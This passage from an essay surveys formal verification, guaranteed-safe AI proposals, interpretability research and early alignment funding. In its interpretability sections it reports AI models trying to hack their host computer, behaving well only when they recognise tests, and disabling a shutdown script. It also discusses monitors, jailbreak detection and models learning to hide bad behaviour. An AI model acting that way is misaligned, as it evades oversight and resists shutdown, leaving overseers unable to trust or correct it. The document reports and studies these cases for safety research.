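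Compilers provide the best comparison between proved and ordinary software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years generating random C programs, compiling them with different compilers and comparing the results. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had largely proved correct. The Utah team found bugs that produced wrong code in every other compiler they tested, but found none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

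Researchers did find errors in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. In one case, the formal model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the real processor couldn't accept, although the assembler rejected them.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified protocols to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols themselves. The team then wrote a toolkit to test the parts where they had found bugs, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

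These studies support both sides of the old dispute. Proof nearly eliminated the errors it covered, which De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible for any system big enough to do real work. The remaining errors were in specifications and in assumptions about everything around the program, where they and Fetzer had said to look. The proofs also showed testers where to concentrate, so proof and testing worked well together.

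### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal would apply the same approach to advanced AI, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In a hypothetical example, an AI system operates the gate of a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water. The world model assumes that at most 5 units flow in each hour. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100. A simple safeguard overrides the AI whenever the level is above 95 and releases at least 5 units over the next hour.

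The verifier can check the proof easily. If the level is 95 or below, it can rise to 100 at most. If it is above 95, at least as much water leaves as enters, so it can't rise. A reservoir that starts within its limit therefore stays within it, whatever the AI does. Nobody has to understand the neural network, which is a large advantage over trying to prove something about its billions of weights.

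Then a storm brings 12 units in an hour when the level is 95. The level rises to 107 and the town floods, though the certificate is still valid. The designers could have used a probability instead. If they believed the inflow exceeded 5 units in at most one hour in 100,000, they could guarantee that the risk of a flood over a year of 8,760 hours was no more than about 8.8 per cent. This would state the risk openly and give the town a reason to build a higher dam. But the guarantee is only as good as the estimate, and it would take more than eleven years to collect even 100,000 hours of records.

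Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such guarantees won't protect people from the threats that worry them most. Proofs are about symbols, so people shouldn't expect the same certainty about the physical world. The worst threats, such as new pathogens, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail, and even a perfect model would require precise measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson doubted that AI would solve these problems soon. He added that a certificate can't by itself show that a particular machine is the one it describes, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

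Some of this criticism is aimed at stronger claims that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made in 2023 about provably safe systems. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, promise a guarantee relative to a world model, not certainty about the world itself. They compare it with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask for a quantified risk of failure. The model can be deliberately pessimistic, with ranges instead of exact numbers, much as in Kosoy's theory. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup if they diverge. Nora Ammann, another co-author, defended the approach on similar grounds in early 2025.

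This is a good answer for reservoirs, power grids and other systems with well-understood physics and a limited set of actions. It is much less convincing for an AI assistant that writes software, gives advice and talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to include how those people react. De Millo and colleagues similarly wrote that babysitting one sleeping child doesn't scale up to raising a family of ten. The proposal's supporters can reply that narrow systems would still be valuable, and the UK research agency ARIA backed that idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI.

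### AI agents write the proofs

For decades, the strongest practical argument against formal verification was its cost. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early test by the verification company Galois, found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person to manage the project. The human role shrank quickly after that.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in August 2026. The agents worked in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, in which a small central program called the kernel checks every step. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, using about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's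 *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The company Axiom Math went further in October. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and wrote 43.1 million lines. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, that would have taken more than 4,000 person-years. Line counts are a poor measure because AI agents write long-winded proofs, but no reasonable correction would close a gap this large.

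Now that proofs take little effort to produce, two related objections from 1979 also fail. Agents can redo a long verification every time a program changes, which De Millo and colleagues thought no one would do. They also thought a proof was worthless unless people read it. Nobody will read 43 million lines, but the kernel has checked them, so nobody has to.

The agents even found errors that mathematicians had missed in decades of reading. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and use a different argument to avoid it. This counts against De Millo and colleagues' claim that other mathematicians correct such errors and formal logic doesn't.

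These proofs are not elegant, and Anthropic's isn't yet in a form suitable for Lean's main mathematical library. A taste for elegance therefore can't explain why people want the proofs, though it may explain why they chose such famous theorems.

AI has also made proofs about software easier to produce. Levine (2026) posted the abstract of *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, which describes a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs. Levine found it interesting but thought the claim that nobody needs to test anything was "a wee bit aggressive".

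Programs that have been proved correct still need testing. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than 1,024 megabytes and then decompressing it returns the original. Then kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested the new version with unusual inputs and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, along with a second fault that allowed a denial-of-service attack. A commenter on the forum thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) objected that neither fault was in the proved code. The memory error was in software that the proof took for granted, and the second fault came from a missing specification. The commenter is right, and Fonseca's team found the same thing in 2017.

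### What cheap proof leaves unsolved

A proof checker is also a program running on a machine, so Fetzer's gap applies to it too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault in which Lean's logical definition of an operation disagreed with the compiled code. A release note from Lean (2026) describes a more serious fault in the kernel, which a malicious program could use to get a false theorem accepted. Developers fixed both. Finding such faults is manageable because many people can examine one small kernel and write independent checkers. Anthropic ran two external checkers on its proof.

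The harder job is to make sure the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Any competent reader could spot this error, but a statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's depends on about 5,600, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI published about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

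A proof can help mathematicians check that they stated a theorem correctly. If Axiom's agents had defined one of the 26 exceptional groups wrongly, the classification would probably have been false, and they couldn't have proved it. Xena therefore treats the proof's existence as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Anthropic's agents also checked each other's intermediate statements before working on them and caught several false ones.

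Safety specifications don't have this protection. Omitting account b weakened the bank's specification, and it is easier to prove that a program meets a weaker specification. An AI system told to write a program and prove it correct would get no warning that a requirement was missing. It might even exploit the omission, since the easiest program to prove correct may be one that does nothing, or one that does something harmful that nobody thought to forbid. If the same system also wrote the specification, people would lose the independent check that De Millo and colleagues considered essential.

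Easier proofs should therefore help alignment most where people can already specify what they want. The programs that confine an AI system, control its access to files or record its actions are ordinary software, and seL4 shows that people can write useful specifications for such software. A proof that the AI system won't harm anyone still requires definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues found hard to supply, and a model of everyone the system might affect.

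## Interpretability and the aim of complete explanation

A proof about a program covers only the requirements written down for it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can begin without written requirements because they study a network that already exists. Many of them hoped to understand large models completely, and a study of a very small network made that hope look reasonable.

### Addition as rotation

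Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those quickly, and after around 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right.

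The team found that the network had learned to add by rotating. If 113 points are evenly spaced around a circle and numbered from 0, point 100 is at about 318.6 degrees and point 20 is at about 63.7. These angles add up to about 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of point 7. Dropping the full turn is the same as subtracting 113 from 120, so the result is the remainder when 120 is divided by 113.

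The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. It turns each input a into two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step goes.
2. It combines the coordinates of a and b using a school identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

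A single value of k would be enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers score very close to 1. The network the team studied in most detail uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. The table shows this calculation for 100 + 20, slightly simplified by counting all five equally.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Total score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
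| 8 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores more than 2.59, so the correct one wins easily.

People understandably found this satisfying, because a few lines of trigonometry account for a network with about 226,000 weights that nobody had taught any trigonometry. The explanation also survived demanding tests. Five cosine terms captured 95 per cent of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores. When the team deleted everything in those scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the part the theory described performed better than the full network. Deleting any one of the five made the network much worse.

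The explanation also accounted for grokking, the network's late jump in performance. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the rotation method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

### What didn't carry over

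Even this explanation had a gap, according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). The team had worked out what the network's layer of neurons computes, but not how the neurons compute it. Later researchers also found that networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings could produce different circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations and remarks that "Fourier transforms are elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

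Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work, and they expected larger models to use bigger and more numerous circuits. It also helped that modular addition has an exact rule, which made the algorithm easier to recognise, whereas nobody knows a comparable rule for a task like continuing a business letter.

DeepMind researchers tried a similar analysis in 2023 on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, reports that the researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to handle one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

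### Sparse autoencoders

To explain a large network by its parts, researchers have to decide what the parts are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) called this the first step and argued that individual neurons were the wrong choice because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across several. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. This gains nothing with three neurons, which form only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

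Researchers hoped to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders and their large dictionaries of features. If x is the list of neuron activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training tries to make the approximation accurate while keeping nearly all the f's at zero.

Suppose a network has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: cat at (1, 0), car at (0, 1) and boat at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be three units of cat plus four of car, or five units of boat. Both reproduce it exactly, but the autoencoder selects boat because that uses only one feature. A preference for simple explanations is therefore part of the method. If the input in fact showed a cat in a car, the simple explanation is wrong, but the accuracy score and the feature count would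 not reveal the mistake.

Still, the possible reward was large. Researchers wouldn't need to guess in advance which concepts mattered. If the features were right, they could read any activation in the model and trace how features combine into circuits. Early results in a 512-neuron model looked impressive and included a feature that seemed to represent God.

The evidence became less clear in 2024 and 2025. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. A feature that apparently meant "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring or to text with no logical connection to religion.

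### Google DeepMind's tests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples.

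The team expected autoencoders to do best on unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up real signs of harmful intent, whereas one that used every activation might learn quirks of its training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with two jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen.

The opposite happened. Even on the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

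Another experiment suggests a reason. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the real ones, the probes' score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information that mattered mostly when conditions changed, and people who want to monitor future AI systems need that information.

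This was only one task, and Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had learned the model's concepts badly or whether "harmful intent" isn't a simple concept inside the model. But other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and found that the autoencoder probes did better only rarely, mainly when the labels were very unreliable. The studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda contributed to both. However, an Anthropic group found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

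*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team behind the wider comparison was repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong rival method. The team admits that "we really wanted SAEs to win!", but they published the negative result anyway.

Sparse autoencoders still had some uses. They helped the DeepMind team notice a fault in its data, which was that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team noticed this because one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Correcting the fault also helped the linear probes, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults with simpler tools.

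Autoencoders remain most useful when people don't know what they are looking for. One example is finding a deliberately hidden goal, the kind of result that now inspires Nanda. Anthropic used an autoencoder to investigate why its Mythos model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. When the company blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The labels may have been accurate, but they didn't show how the model used the features.

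### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now starts from a real goal, such as finding out whether a model is secretly scheming, and chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models. A proxy task is good only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal.

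The team blamed its slow progress in 2024 partly on the lack of such tasks. It had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and new designs kept improving on this measure. But perfect reconstruction, though desirable, was unrealistic, and the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, the team felt it had learned little about whether autoencoders were the right approach. The *Takeaways* post also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

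The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate then rose to about 8 per cent.

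That figure isn't the model's true rate of misalignment, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and the tests were artificial. The direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this. But the 0 per cent was clearly misleading, and Lindsey's team discovered that without fully explaining the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions.

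The DeepMind team also advises researchers to try the simplest method first. The company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team had planned to examine the model's activations if necessary, but began by reading its written reasoning. This seemed to show confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown did, the model always complied.

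In the announcement, the team says it sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own members, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying, and thinks this often leads to bad decisions. It also expects the field to do too much basic science driven by curiosity, because many researchers find that work most appealing. The team members are describing their own mistakes, which makes them better witnesses than most critics. But a fancy technique isn't necessarily elegant in the sense of being short and general. A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, so someone who only wanted brevity might have chosen the probe.

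The team suggests keeping curiosity in check by exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then showing that the insight helps with some proxy task. Ngo replied that this kind of reasoning drives people away from important discoveries. The team acknowledges that the most valuable insights may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks the next researcher to join would do more good by being pragmatic.

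### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued more broadly in May 2025 that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a living body, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. In their view, AI researchers shouldn't expect to understand a model by starting with its neurons, just as meteorologists don't follow individual molecules.

They also doubt that anyone could compress a model into an explanation people can grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. Any summary will also leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

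The compression argument is right that a paragraph is too short for a complete explanation, but a complete explanation can be longer. Biologists understand a great deal without memorizing all of biology, because they can look up what they need. How far a network can be compressed also depends on the task. The modular addition network takes up nearly a megabyte, but its explanation fits in a few hundred characters. Language contains so many arbitrary facts that no explanation of a language model could be nearly as compact. The point about unusual cases is stronger than the compression argument, because a safety researcher can't know in advance which details are safe to leave out.

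The essay also lists methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In a 2020 study, the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they used a different dataset, the neuron responded to other kinds.

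*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes the same problem more generally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that apparently responded to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. A neat explanation is therefore weak evidence until researchers have checked that their method doesn't produce equally neat ones for a random network.

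AI Frontiers calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which looks too harsh after the Sonnet 4.5 result. The essay recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Lindsey's subtraction is closer to representation engineering than to a complete explanation.

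Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the field's persistence to taste. They use an old distinction between "neats", who want clean theories, and "scruffies", who accept whatever works, and say mechanistic interpretability attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes". When Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing so openly and offered a second explanation, the community's "genius worship culture". He thought the community should reflect on this culture, and named Chris Olah as the person it had worshipped.

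Taste and admiration are different explanations. Someone who works on circuits because Olah is admired is responding to prestige and may not care about neatness. Hendrycks can show that he doubted interpretability early, since he left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. But that doesn't show why others disagreed with him, and neither he nor the essay offers evidence that they were motivated by taste or admiration rather than an honest belief that the work would succeed.

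### Gao's defence and the problem of two scoreboards

Leo Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential reward justifies the attempt. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the attempt to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess from those, or use a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step and often exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working, which matters if future AI systems differ a lot from current ones.

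Gao's team reports its main evidence in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in its sparsely connected models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. A circuit could still do its task when the team disabled the rest of the model, and disabling the circuit alone severely damaged performance on the task.

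Because these results may not carry over to ordinary models, Gao's team has started to connect the two kinds of model through "bridges", which translate the activity of one into the terms of the other. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights, but it also cites a post warning that circuits of this kind may be interpretable yet unfaithful.

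Gao disagrees with the claim that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity its explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can think of. Stricter tests therefore make new results look less impressive than older ones, which discourages researchers from publishing. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more.

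One commenter objected that full understanding is unattainable even if people can look up the details as they need them. To be certain of one answer about a model, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. In some networks, other parts also take over when researchers disable a part to see what it does. The commenter suspected that anyone who settles for well-supported answers instead of certain ones is already doing pragmatic interpretability. That seems right, and it makes the two camps seem closer than their titles suggest.

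Another commenter defended ambitious work by raising a worry like Christiano's about penalties, that a model trained against a signal of bad behaviour may learn to hide the behaviour. Understanding what causes the behaviour might let developers fix the cause instead. DeepMind's approach has no good way to prevent this hiding yet, although it isn't clear that ambitious methods would prevent it either.

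In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described how proxy tasks could crowd out understanding. Interpretability research is judged both by what people learn about a model and by how much a method improves some useful measure. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, but pragmatic researchers have to compete with methods that ignore the internals and need less of both. The critic argued that over time only work that improves the measure will survive, even if nobody learns anything from it.

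The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, a technique in which one AI model describes another's activations in English. The descriptions can be useful, but the technique's developers say they can't tell which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and that the describing model may report things that aren't in the activation. Such a tool may do well on a proxy task without explaining anything.

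The DeepMind team had already partly answered this worry, since it counts a surprising prediction that turns out to be correct as success on a proxy task. Predicting the effect of altering a circuit is a test of understanding. But it is easier to report in a paper that a method beat the alternatives than that a prediction was surprising, so the critic may be right about what happens in practice. Lindsey's team, whose work the DeepMind researchers admire, offers a possible compromise. It mostly follows its curiosity while investigating, then uses objective tasks to check the result.

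### Are networks tidier than people thought?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped persuade the field that neurons were hopelessly mixed, changed his mind. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the original evidence. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took it to show that the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

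He also retrained the image network with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent did in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Smaller versions also kept unrelated concepts separate, but their concepts were broader, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

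Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these cases have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures of functions arise because neurons grow new branches during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

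The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included, as Cammarata acknowledges. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the outcome. But his colleagues ran tests that are harder to pass with an explanation that merely sounds plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's specialist sections also raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The team still found some neurons with several unrelated jobs.

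Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to both the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what makes the neuron fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

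There was a similar surprise with networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers thought their method was much messier than the one for addition, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had been analysing it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the right tool, the network's workings look as neat as they do for addition. This is a small example of Ngo's point that a subject may look messy only because nobody has found the right way to describe it.

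A large language model may have parts that are easy to understand and still be too big to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who labelled them all correctly would still have to explain how they produce a word together.

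Safety researchers may also be able to read a model's neurons without learning what they most want to know. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may be wrong in the rare situations where a model would do something dangerous.

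The first practical results are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they help auditors find behaviour that other researchers have hidden in a model. The paper also found that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

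### Taste, hope or poor measurement?

Researchers started this work because they had reasonable hopes for it. In late 2023 they understood one small network unusually well, had a plausible theory of why neurons were so confusing, and had a new method that produced readable features in a small model. If the method had worked on large models, it would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability, so even people who gave it only a modest chance could sensibly have backed it.

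Poor measurement best explains why researchers took so long to find out that sparse autoencoders were disappointing. Suppose, for illustration, that a team starts with a 40 per cent chance that autoencoders are the right approach. Better designs will probably reduce the reconstruction error whether or not the approach is right, so a fall in the error shouldn't change that estimate. A fair comparison with linear probes is more informative. If autoencoders would outperform probes 70 per cent of the time when they are the right approach and 20 per cent of the time when they aren't, one loss lowers the chance to 20 per cent, and a second independent loss lowers it to about 9. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on reconstruction error, and changed direction once it and others had compared autoencoders with probes. If the team had valued the project's beauty above its results, it would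 have found reasons to continue.

If Cammarata is right, poor measurement also led the field to autoencoders, because weak tools made neurons look meaningless and researchers gave up on them. Their mistake would then have been in how they looked for a complete explanation, and the aim may have been more realistic than Hendrycks and Hiscott believed.

Taste probably had its greatest effect on what people measured. Linear probes were easy to use and well known, and anyone could have compared them with autoencoders in 2023. The researchers who eventually did so say they wanted autoencoders to win or had a weakness for fancy techniques. But a slightly better reconstruction score was also easy to publish, and it is the sort of quick, checkable result that Wentworth thinks draws researchers. Although the field aimed for complete explanation, its daily work consisted largely of improving that score.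 The delay therefore fits a preference for tractable work at least as well as a preference for elegance.

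## Where people and money went

We can check these explanations against grants and headcounts without relying on anyone's account of their own motives. The best-documented early choices in alignment are those of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Ngo reports in his retrospective that it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and that the next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. He concludes that Holden Karnofsky, who led this work, based the size of grants on conventional prestige when he should have rewarded MIRI for seeing the risks of advanced AI so early.

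### What MIRI received, and why

The foundation's pages confirm both figures for MIRI. For the 2016 review, MIRI chose five recent results. Eight outside academics and advisers including Christiano, Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, assessed the results that had been written up. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. One paper impressed its reviewer, but the advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within two decades, a scenario that now looks likely.

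Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger option of $1.5 million a year, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Ngo describes the $500,000 as largely a "participation grant", a payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy gave that reason but said it explained only part of the sum. It also gave the grant because it doubted its own judgement, wanted researchers who approached the problem differently, and credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early.

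MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would need much longer discussions to appreciate the work. If that was right, their low opinion was very weak evidence about its progress. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about alignment the longest, had the most favourable view, and the foundation took this as a reason to be less sure of its own low opinion.

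Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two reasons for the increase a year later. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The foundation had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement. The foundation remained sceptical, but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

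The 2017 grant came to $1.25 million a year for three years, about half of MIRI's annual budget. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500, spread over two years. In 2020, it gave $7,703,750, an amount based on the combined judgements of a committee. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

The 2017 increase supports Ngo to some extent, because one endorsement from a respected outsider made such a difference. But the university grants don't show a simple preference for prestige. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave Mila, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, $2.4 million over four years. At $600,000 a year, this was less than half of MIRI's annual funding from the same source. The comparison is imperfect, since MIRI needed the money to pay most of its staff and Mila had other sources of income.

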